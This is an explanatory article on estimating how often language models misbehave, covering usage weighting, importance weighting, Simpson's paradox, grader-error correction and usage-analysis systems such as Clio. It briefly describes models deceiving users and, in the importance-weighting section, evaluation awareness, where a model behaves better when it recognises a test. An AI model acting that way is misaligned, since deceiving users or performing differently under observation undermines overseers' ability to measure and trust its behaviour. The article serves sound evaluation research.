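# Weighting AI propensity rates by real deployment usage

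## Why a behavior rate depends on the situations counted

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes do things that their developers tried to prevent. A model may tell a user that it ran a calculation when it didn't, or write sexual content that its developer forbids. Developers want to know how often this happens, ideally before they release a model. One way to find out is to study what people use the model for, measure how often it misbehaves in each kind of use, and average the results so that common uses count for more than rare ones. Software engineers have tested ordinary programs this way since at least the 1980s.

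A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do in given circumstances, not what it can do. For example, current models can write a convincing lie, but their propensity to lie to the person they are working for is how often, and when, they do so. Researchers measure a propensity with a *behavior rate*, the share of a model's responses, conversations or users where a defined behavior occurs.

The claim that a model deceives users 1% of the time doesn't specify whether it counts responses or conversations. If each conversation contains twenty responses, and each response has an independent 1% chance of being deceptive, about 18% of conversations contain a deception. If the model instead lies in every response in 1% of conversations and never in the others, the rate is 1% for both responses and conversations.

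A behavior rate depends on the situations it is averaged over. Suppose a model deceives in 30% of its responses when a test prompt has it sell a faulty product on commission, and in one response in 100,000 when a user wants help with a spreadsheet. An evaluator can report any rate between those two by changing the mix of prompts, without changing the model. If one prompt in thirty is a sales prompt, for example, the rate is about 1%. A behavior rate therefore describes a model together with a *reference distribution*, the mix of situations used for the average. Nobody can check or use the 1% figure unless the evaluator states that mix.

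### Stress tests, equal mixes and samples of real use

In a *stress test*, the evaluator picks situations because they are likely to make the model fail. Much pre-release testing works this way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write that prompts in current evaluations often come from "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", though they still consider such tests crucial for catching rare and severe failures. The prompts can also come from real traffic, as in OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which consist of messages that had previously led a model to misbehave. That selection makes the resulting percentage hard to interpret. A model that failed on those messages scores badly because they were chosen for its failures, and a newer model may look better partly because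 they were not chosen for *its* failures. The evaluator does learn that the model can be made to misbehave, and roughly how.

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test prompts that researchers use to compare models, often give equal weight to each category, such as self-harm or hate speech, and combine the results into one score. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. They point out that raw refusal rates "treat all harm categories as equally prevalent", while real requests differ in frequency by orders of magnitude. Equal weighting is tolerable for comparing models, because every model gets the same prompts and a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models on that mix. But two models with different weak spots can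 swap places under another mix, and the score is a poor guide to what users will encounter.

In an example from the same review, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hate and toxicity prompts. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 queries in 10,000 are self-harm requests and about 14 in 10,000 are hate or toxicity requests. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of prompts the model did not refuse by how common such requests are, and get roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate and toxicity. The refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but these weighted rates differ about sixfold before rounding. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, which may not be true.

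The remaining option is to sample real use. The evaluator draws situations at random from *production traffic*, the conversations and tasks that users bring to a deployed model, so that each kind of use appears about as often as it does in practice. This option suits an evaluator who wants to know what users will encounter. Williams and colleagues use it when they give past conversations to an unreleased model and count misbehavior per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one response by the model.

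What counts as "real use" is also a choice. The researchers' main sample covers ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out chats that users marked as temporary, traffic from OpenAI's employees, the enterprise version of ChatGPT, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. The researchers say their estimates best represent this filtered slice. Measuring how the model behaves inside a bank's software would require a different sample.

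### A worked example

This example uses invented figures for a chatbot with three *context types*, or classes of situations in which people use it. The *usage weight* of a context type is its share of real use, measured here as its share of all responses. The *conditional rate* is the behavior rate within that context type.

| Context type | Usage weight | Conditional rate (cases per 100,000 responses) | Contribution to the overall rate | Share of all cases |
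|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Everyday questions | 39.9% | 2 | 0.8 | 23% |
| Long conversations with distressed users | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2.0 | 59% |
| All use | 100% | | 3.4 | 100% |

The overall figure in the last row is the *marginal rate*, which is the average of the conditional rates weighted by usage. For example, out of 100 million responses, 60 million are coding help and produce 600 cases, 39.9 million answer everyday questions and produce 798, and 100,000 belong to long conversations with distressed users and produce 2,000. The total is 3,398 cases, or about 3.4 per 100,000 responses. About 59% of those cases come from the long conversations with distressed users, which account for only 0.1% of responses.

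An evaluator who weighted the three context types equally would report about 668 cases per 100,000, nearly 200 times the marginal rate of 3.4. One who ran a stress test only on distressed users would report 2,000. All three figures correctly describe the same model. But it would be a mistake to quote 668 as a forecast of what users will see, or to quote 3.4 to someone in a long and desperate conversation, where one response in fifty goes wrong.

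### Expected and worst-case behavior

Two separate questions underlie the choice of situations. The first is how many failures a developer should expect across everything people will ask of the model, which is a question about expected behavior. The second is about the worst case, and asks whether the model does something unacceptable in any situation, however unlikely.

Usage weights are essential for answering the first question. They can mislead on the second, because attackers do not choose situations at random. Someone who finds a prompt that gets a model to help with a weapon will keep using it, even if it made up only a billionth of last month's traffic. Severity is another reason the two questions can have different answers. A behavior rate counts every case equally, but a developer might reasonably accept thousands of cases of mild flattery and not a single case of a more harmful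 behavior. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues distinguish levels of severity.

Software engineers had already made much the same distinction. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues separate "debug testing", in which testers look for defects to remove, from "operational testing", in which they try to gain confidence that the program is reliable. They add that most testing techniques serve both goals to some degree, which seems true of language models too. Williams and colleagues, for example, search their replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehavior as well as counting the known ones.

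There is much less freedom, however, in choosing situations for estimating reliability. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) discuss tests in which a random process produces each case with the probability it would have in actual use. They say that only this kind of testing directly supports estimates of reliability. It also tends to expose defects that cause frequent failures before those that cause rare ones, which is efficient for the programmers who fix them.

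### Musa's operational profile

The principle of testing a system in proportion to its use owes much to John Musa, a software engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) noted that even a modest program accepts far more combinations of inputs than testers could try, a problem that also arises in testing language models. They therefore treated the inputs as random draws, some more frequent than others, and called the inputs together with their relative frequencies the *operational profile*. A tester who selects cases in those proportions can say, at a stated level of confidence, how likely the program is to run for a given time without failing "in a probabilistically defined environment", that is, when its inputs follow the operational profile.

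In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) defined an operational profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa argued that if tests follow this profile and schedule delays cut them short, the most-used operations will already have received the most testing, and the program will be about as reliable as the available test time could make it.

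*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, Laurie Williams's 2014 tutorial on Musa's method, illustrates the argument with a small calculation. In the example, 90% of a program's runs use operation A and 10% use operation B. Each operation has ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to fix ten faults. If the team splits its time evenly, five faults remain in each operation, and weighting them by use gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it works nine hours on A and one on B, one fault remains in A and nine in B, and the weighted figure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

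Extending the tutorial's example, spending ten hours on A and none on B would lower the weighted figure to 1.0, the best possible score, but leave every fault in B in place. This split minimizes expected failures, but an engineer who knows that B shuts down a reactor would have a very good reason to object to it.

Musa's method allows for such cases. In a later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa explains that testers set the frequency of tests "based primarily on use but also modified to account for critical operations". The article's example, adapted from an AT&T project, is a call-forwarding service with 500 test cases to allocate. Processing a fax call makes up 17% of use and gets 85 test cases. Recovering from a hardware failure makes up only one operation in a million, so it would get none if test cases were allocated by use alone.

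Laurie Williams shows how the correction works, using tables from Musa's 2004 book. Testers give every operation at least one test. They also set a stricter failure target for each *critical* operation, one whose success adds a great deal of value and whose failure would greatly affect human life, cost or what the system can do. In the example, the service as a whole may fail 100 times per million calls, but hardware recovery may fail only 0.025 times per million. The first target is 4,000 times the second, so testers multiply hardware recovery's share of the tests by 4,000. With 500 tests and an original share of 0.000001, hardware recovery gets 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 tests.

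Two tests are too few to demonstrate a failure rate of 0.025 per million, but the correction ensures that someone tries the operation at all. It also makes hardware recovery 0.4% of the tests, compared with 0.0001% of use, so the failure rate across the 500 tests no longer estimates the failure rate in the field unless the tester reweights the results to match real use. Musa and Ackerman dealt with a milder version of this problem in 1989. Testers on one project avoided repeating similar cases, which made their tests about twice as demanding as real use, so they expected the program to fail in operation at half the measured rate.

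Musa was not very worried about errors in the profile and held that a flawed one is far better than none. His view is probably sound where failure rates differ little between operations, but it may carry over less well to language models. In the invented chatbot above, the rates differ by a factor of 2,000. If distressed users made up 0.2% of use rather than 0.1%, and everyday questions correspondingly less, the marginal rate would rise from 3.4 to 5.4 per 100,000.

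The larger difference is in the list of operations. The call-forwarding service has eleven, and the engineers who built it know all of them. Poore and Trammell write in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) that a description of use has to cover "the infrequent and exceptional as well as the common and typical". Hardware recovery could get its two tests because an engineer had listed it as an operation. A chatbot accepts anything people can type, and analysts make up its context types afterwards from whatever traffic they have looked at. A rare kind of conversation that no analyst has thought to separate has no row in the table, so nobody can give it extra tests.

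## The arithmetic of weighting and what an average hides

Written as a formula, the marginal rate has one term for each context type. If w stands for a usage weight and r for a conditional rate, it is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where the weights add up to 1. For the invented chatbot, the sum came to about 3.4 per 100,000 responses.

The weights usually come from a study of usage and the conditional rates from tests, so either can be wrong while the other is right. An error in the weights matters most when it moves use between categories with very different conditional rates. Doubling the share of distressed users added 2 per 100,000 to the chatbot's marginal rate, but moving the same 0.1% of use from coding help to everyday questions would add only 0.001 per 100,000. A usage study can therefore use a rough boundary between coding and everyday questions, but it has to measure the share of distressed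 users accurately.

### Turning test results into a usage rate

Evaluators often have results from a test whose mix of situations differs from real use. Call the test's mix Q and the mix in real use P. *Importance weighting* converts results from one to the other. Instead of counting each failure as one, the evaluator counts it as P(x)/Q(x), which is how common the situation x is in real use divided by how common it is in the test. With n test prompts, the estimate is

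rate under P ≈ (1/n) × (sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all the failures)

The method also works outside language models. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses the same ratio to estimate how accurate a sound classifier will be in deployment when the labeled recordings are an unrepresentative subset. The ratio also corrects the results of Musa's call-forwarding tests, where testers multiplied hardware recovery's share by 4,000, so each hardware recovery failure should count as 1/4,000 of a failure.

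Suppose an evaluator tests the invented chatbot with 1,000 prompts in each context. A failure in coding help counts as 0.6 ÷ 0.333 = 1.8, a failure on an everyday question as about 1.2, and a failure with a distressed user as 0.003. The evaluator should expect 20 failures with distressed users, which together contribute 20 × 0.003 ÷ 3,000, or the correct 2.0 per 100,000.

The common context types cause the problem. The 1,000 coding prompts have only about a 1% chance of producing any failure, but a single one would add 1.8 ÷ 3,000, or 60 per 100,000, to the estimate. An everyday failure has about a 2% chance of occurring and would add 40. So about 97% of the time the evaluator sees neither and gets an estimate near 2.0, and the rest of the time the estimate is above 40. The average over many repetitions is the true 3.4, but almost no single test gives an estimate close to that.

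*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness when weighting responses rather than prompts. The method samples failures from a model altered to fail more often, then weights each one by how much more or less likely the model of interest is to write that response than the altered model. The estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot when a few failures account for most of the total weight.

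One remedy is to include some prompts from real use in the test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its test problems where a language model is likely to fail, then adds problems from the ordinary mix to keep the weights bounded. If a tenth of the test prompts come from real use, no situation can be more than ten times as common in use as in the test, so no failure can have a weight above ten.

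Weighting assumes that the model fails as often on a test prompt as it would on the matching real one. When the weights apply to whole context types, such as conversations with distressed users, the test users must be about as difficult as real ones, which is doubtful if an employee made them up. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also break the assumption, because a model that behaves better under test will have a lower failure rate within each context type than it would in deployment. Weighting corrects for how often situations occur, but it can't correct for either of these problems.

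### Overlap, and what a clean test leaves open

Importance weighting also requires *overlap*, which means the test must be able to produce every situation in which the model fails in real use. If distressed users never appear in the test, there are no failures among them to reweight, and the weight's denominator, Q(x), is zero. The evaluator then knows only that this part of use contributes between zero and its full usage weight to the overall rate. For 0.1% of use, that range is 0 to 100 cases per 100,000, compared with a true marginal rate of 3.4.

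Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, without an assumption linking P to Q, even a model that passes every prompt in a test drawn from Q has no upper bound on its failure rate under P. The test does bound the failure rate under Q. For example, zero failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of adversarial prompts, gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.57% if the prompts are independent.

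Suppose a model always fails in some region A of possible situations and never fails anywhere else. If one test prompt in a million falls in A, a test with 520 prompts has a 99.95% chance of missing A entirely, so it will almost certainly find no failures. But if 99% of real use falls in A, users will see a failure 99% of the time. Since A can be arbitrarily rare in the test and arbitrarily common in use, a test result with no failures doesn't by itself rule out any failure rate below 100% in use.

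A developer would notice a chatbot that failed 99% of the time, so we shouldn't expect to encounter this exact model. But that conclusion relies on knowledge from outside the test. Such knowledge is also needed to rule out less extreme cases, such as a model that fails badly in 0.1% of use that the test never covers.

One linking assumption is a cap on how much more common any situation is in use than in the test. With a cap of 10, the rate under P can be at most ten times the rate under Q, so the AdvBench bound becomes 5.7%. With a cap of 100, it becomes 57%, which is close to useless. The evaluator needs evidence about usage to defend any such cap. Defending one won't be easy for public benchmarks, whose prompts Kaur found to differ measurably from ordinary user queries. It is much easier when the test prompts are a random sample of recent traffic, because P and Q then differ mainly through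 filtering and the passage of time.

### Better in every context and worse overall

Comparing two models' marginal rates can mislead even when the evaluator knows every weight and conditional rate exactly. Suppose 99% of model A's use is everyday use, where it misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 responses, and 1% is crisis use, where it misbehaves 1,000 times per 100,000. Its marginal rate is 9.9 + 10 = 19.9 per 100,000. Model B misbehaves less in both contexts, 8 times per 100,000 in everyday use and 800 in crisis use, but 5% of its use is crisis use, so its marginal rate is higher, at 7.6 + 40 = 47.6 per 100,000.

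So B's rate is 20% lower than A's in each context but about 2.4 times as high overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Keiding and Clayton, two biostatisticians, attribute a related disagreement over how to summarize rates to the difference between "a ratio of averages and an average of ratios". Here the ratio of the averages is about 2.4, and the average of the ratios is 0.8.

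Someone staffing a team to handle the resulting complaints needs B's rate on its own mix, 47.6, because that is how many cases will arrive. Someone choosing between the models should compare them on the same mix. On A's mix, B's rate would be 15.9 against A's 19.9, and on B's mix, A's rate would be 59.5 against B's 47.6. B has the lower rate on both mixes, but the choice of mix could change which model has the lower rate if each were better in a different context.

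The mixes may differ partly because people in crisis moved to B, which responds to them better. B's worse overall rate would then be partly a result of its better behavior.

Demographers have had to deal with this for a long time, since a town full of retired people has a higher death rate than a student town even if both are equally healthy places to live. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for splitting the difference between two rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. In the terms used here, each context type contributes

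- (average of the two conditional rates) × (change in usage weight), and
- (average of the two usage weights) × (change in conditional rate).

The sum of the first products is the part due to changed weights, and the sum of the second is the part due to changed conditional rates. The two parts add up to the full difference. The table shows this split for the move from A to B, with rates per 100,000 responses.

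| Context type | A: weight and rate | B: weight and rate | Due to changed weights | Due to changed conditional rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | 99%, 10 | 95%, 8 | −0.36 | −1.94 |
| Crisis use | 1%, 1,000 | 5%, 800 | +36.00 | −6.00 |
| All use | 19.9 | 47.6 | +35.64 | −7.94 |

The marginal rate rose by 27.7. The change in who uses the model added 35.6, and the improvement in behavior took away 7.9.

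Kitagawa also gave a version with a third part for the interaction between the two changes. If A is the baseline, changed weights account for +39.6, changed conditional rates for −4.0, and the interaction for −7.9. The interaction is negative because the model that received more crisis conversations also handles them better. The two-part version splits the interaction equally between the other two parts, which is tidy but somewhat arbitrary, so an evaluator should state which version a figure comes from.

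Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only each group's rate and share, not individual records. A company could therefore publish such a breakdown without releasing anyone's conversations.

The result depends on how finely the analyst divides up use. Suppose crisis use covers both brief requests for a helpline number and hour-long conversations, and the long ones, which have a higher rate of the behavior, become more common. The conditional rate for crisis use then rises even if the model handles each kind as before. The formula counts this as a change in the model's behavior, although the mix of conversations caused it. The analyst could detect the mistake only by using a finer set of context types.

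Williams and colleagues make a related split of the error in their misbehavior forecasts. They run the same model on conversations from an older and a newer deployment, so any difference in its rate of misbehavior comes from the conversations. Then they compare the model's simulated rate on the newer conversations with its actual rate in production, which isolates the effect of differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

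### Responses, conversations and users

Weights and conditional rates have to use the same unit. Suppose the long conversations in the invented chatbot average 40 responses and all other conversations average four. Distressed users then account for 0.1% of responses but only about 0.01% of conversations. An analyst who multiplies a weight based on conversations by a conditional rate based on responses gets a contribution of 0.2 per 100,000 instead of 2.0. This mistake is easy to make when one team measures usage and another runs the tests.

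Readers can't always convert published results from one unit to another. Kaur's example comes from the model card (a developer's description of a model and its test results) for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that on four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur notes that the rate per response is closer to what users experience.

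Repeated responses to the same prompt also provide less information than the same number of independent responses, because they tend to fail together. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten responses per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, a sample of 10,000 responses provides about as much information as 5,300 independent ones. Kaur adds that when an expert sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, they count as a single trial.

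Williams and colleagues draw user messages uniformly at random and grade only the response to each. A conversation with 40 eligible messages is therefore 40 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. This is right for estimating how many bad responses a model will give, but less suitable for estimating how many people will receive one, since a few heavy users can supply a large share of the sample.

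A rate per user needs a time period as well. If someone gets 1,000 responses a month to everyday questions, each with an independent 2 in 100,000 chance of misbehavior, their chance of seeing at least one case is about 2% in a month and 21% in a year. A report could give either figure as "the share of users affected".

### Giving severity its own weight

Usage weights don't account for how bad a failure is. Suppose that per 100,000 responses a model flatters the user 500 times and encourages self-harm once. Hardly anyone would want an update that halved the flattery but doubled the encouragement of self-harm, yet it would cut the combined rate from 501 to 252, which looks like a large improvement.

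Risk analysts account for severity by multiplying it by likelihood. If one case of encouraging self-harm counts as much as 1,000 cases of flattery, the weighted total rises from 1,500 to 2,250, and the update counts as worse, as it should. But the factor of 1,000 is a value judgment, and with a factor of 100 the same update would count as an improvement. Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks and found that only 14 of the 36 that distinguish levels of severity give a principled justification for those distinctions.

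Their own trial benchmark on adolescent mental health starts from a four-level clinical scale, which experts converted into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so one case at the top level counts as much as ten at the level weighted 0.1. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model. Much of that gap must come from the assumed platform shares, 59% for OpenAI and 3% for Anthropic. The burden may be the right figure for deciding where to intervene first, but it isn't evidence that one model behaves 14 times worse than the other.

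Severity can also be measured in money. In a rough copyright calculation, Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate on a benchmark (0.6%) by the share of queries that try to get around a model's rules (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to litigation (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. This measure is convenient for a company's lawyers, but it gives little weight to harms that don't lead to lawsuits.

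It is probably best to publish a separate rate for each severity level, and to include a combined score only with the weights used to calculate it. Readers who would weight flattery and self-harm differently can then recalculate the score.

### When the grader is wrong

Reading 100,000 responses to find ten bad ones would take too long, so evaluators usually rely on a *grader*, a model or classifier that decides whether a response shows the behavior. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean responses that it does not flag.

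Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 responses and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It flags nine of the ten true cases and 0.1% of the 99,990 clean responses, or about 100. The measured rate is therefore about 109 per 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

In general,

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

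*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The grader in this example switches from overstating to understating at a true rate of about 1%, and much of the misbehavior that developers worry about is far rarer than that.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

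true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ 0.899 gives 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000, as it should.

The correction works here because the example gives the exact specificity. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 99.95% when it is really 99.9%, the corrected rate is 66 per 100,000. If the evaluator believes it is 99.9% when it is really 99.95%, the grader flags 59 per 100,000 and the corrected rate is minus 46 per 100,000.

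Estimating the grader's specificity precisely takes a great many hand-labeled responses. According to the variance formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), checking this grader on 10,000 responses known to be clean would leave a standard error of about 35 per 100,000 in the estimated rate, when the true rate is 10 per 100,000. Reducing the standard error to 5 per 100,000 would take nearly 500,000 responses.

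Epidemiologists ran into this problem in April 2020, when researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty tests, or 1.5%, came back positive. After adjusting for differences between their sample and the county's population, the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of people there had been infected. Earlier trials of the test had found two false positives among 401 people known to be uninfected. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) included the uncertainty from those trials in the calculation, without the population adjustment, and got an interval from 0 to 1.8%. False positives could have produced nearly all of the positive results. The rate reported in Santa Clara was well over a hundred times the 10 per 100,000 in the example.

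The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is only slightly better than chance. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. If the denominator is exactly zero, the grader flags true cases and clean responses equally often, so its output contains no information about the true rate.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded whether paired items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Because its false positive rate was 3.2%, the correction gave a negative number whenever the reported rate was below that, and the researchers set those estimates to zero. A grader with that false positive rate would be useless for measuring misbehavior that occurs at a rate of 10 per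 100,000.

Graders for narrower behaviors can have much lower false-positive rates. For one category of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues' grader flagged about 1.7 responses per 100,000 in simulated conversations. That figure includes false positives, so the false-positive rate was probably not much higher, which implies a specificity of around 99.998%. The figure doesn't measure how many true cases the grader missed.

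Missed cases are the harder problem when a grader flags nothing, because no correction can recover a rate from zero flags. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human review of the same 100 confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grading model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the pass-or-fail check wasn't connected to those notes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that sensitivity has to be in the same unit as the rate. They measured how many recurring patterns of defects the check caught, not the share of faulty responses it would catch.

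Differences between models are more robust to grader error than the individual rates are. If a grader has the same error rates for both models, subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the false alarms. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the result is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With true rates of 10 and 20 per 100,000, the example grader reports 109 and 118, so a true difference of 10 shows up as 9. Ratios are distorted much more, and a true doubling shows up as an increase of 8%. A poor forecast can therefore look excellent when it is judged by the ratio between the predicted and observed rates and the same false alarms inflate both.

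A grader's error rates may also differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined AI graders that marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Fiedler found that using a single calibration for both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Evaluators should therefore measure a grader's errors again for each new model.

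A grader's error rates may also differ across context types. For example, it may raise more false alarms in conversations about suicide than in coding help. Edwards and colleagues say that sensitivity and specificity must then be allowed to vary by group. The evaluator has to correct the rate for each context type separately before applying the usage weights, which requires labeled examples from every type, including the rare ones.

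When flags are few, it is often cheaper to have people read all of them. In the example, reading the 109 flagged responses would remove the 100 false alarms and leave nine true cases. Dividing nine by the sensitivity of 0.9 then gives the correct rate of 10 per 100,000, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the specificity. The evaluator does still need to know the sensitivity, and measuring it requires a set of true cases found without using the grader.

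## How companies measure usage without reading conversations

The invented chatbot had known usage weights, but a real company has to find out what people do with its model. Having employees read a large sample of conversations is a poor way to do this, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers' unannounced products, and they send far more messages than any team could read. Companies therefore have AI models read the conversations, and analysts see only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations.

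### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. A small model, originally Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants or which languages appear. Anthropic calls each answer a *facet*. Ordinary code computes simple facets, such as the number of turns.
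2. Another model turns each summary of what the user wants into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters with nearby embeddings.
3. A larger model, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence description that fit the first set and not the second.
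4. The larger model proposes broader categories and assigns each cluster to one of them. It repeats this until thousands of clusters sit under a few dozen headings.

The researchers estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

The broadest headings are too vague to serve as context types. When the researchers ran Clio on the public WildChat conversations, it put a philosophy question and a question about the load on a graphics processor under the same heading, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An evaluator who wants usage weights would need the narrower categories or the clusters.

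Clio protects privacy in four ways. The prompt in step 1 tells the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details, and the prompt in step 3 tells it to leave out private information. The system drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model rates each cluster description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody) and removes any that contain private information.

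Tamkin and colleagues used two sampling methods that weight conversations differently. For their general picture of Claude's use, they sampled a million conversations directly, so short and long ones counted equally. For some other analyses, they sampled Claude's responses and kept one per conversation, which favors long conversations. For the invented chatbot, the first method would give long conversations with distressed users only a tenth of the weight needed to calculate a rate per response.

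### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio clustered them, and a model matched each cluster to one of the topics. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On another 19,488 conversations about concerning topics, such as drug manufacturing and extremism, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing such conversations, which lowered the quality of the test data, and partly to overlap between the categories.

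The average topic in the first test had nearly a thousand conversations, or 5% of the total. A context type that makes up 0.1% of use is fifty times rarer, and the test doesn't show whether Clio would find it.

Staff also checked the steps by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main failures were summaries that left out some requests from long conversations on several topics. About 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

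To test the privacy protections, a model rated material from 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries after the first step, and none of the cluster descriptions. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. However, the 5,000 conversations were ordinary ones, and none had been written to defeat the protections.

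### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse. For example, staff ran it after the October 2024 release of a Claude model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. In these safety runs they turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a few authorized employees can trace results back to accounts.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which outsiders designed their own studies using the system, by then called Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch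 when nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives several reasons not to treat cluster sizes as measurements:

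- Two runs on the same data produce different clusters.
- Each conversation goes into a single cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.
- The prompts slightly favor cluster names that describe harm, so a label can sound worse than the typical conversation under it.
- If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in each one, unless it can answer "nothing notable".

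The published accuracy figures also apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic's 2024 paper did not test accuracy on questions about Claude's behavior or the user's emotional state, so the 94% figure is weak evidence of how well the system would recognize a distressed user. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and uses the clusters to understand what each category contains.

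### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages into categories fixed in advance. The researchers defined each set of categories in a prompt, and a model assigned messages to them without any human seeing the text, after an automated filter had removed personal details. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages for context (eDiscovery Today, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). To compare usage with people's jobs and education, the researchers sent queries to a secure "clean room", which returned results only for groups of at least 100 users (United Nations University, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*).

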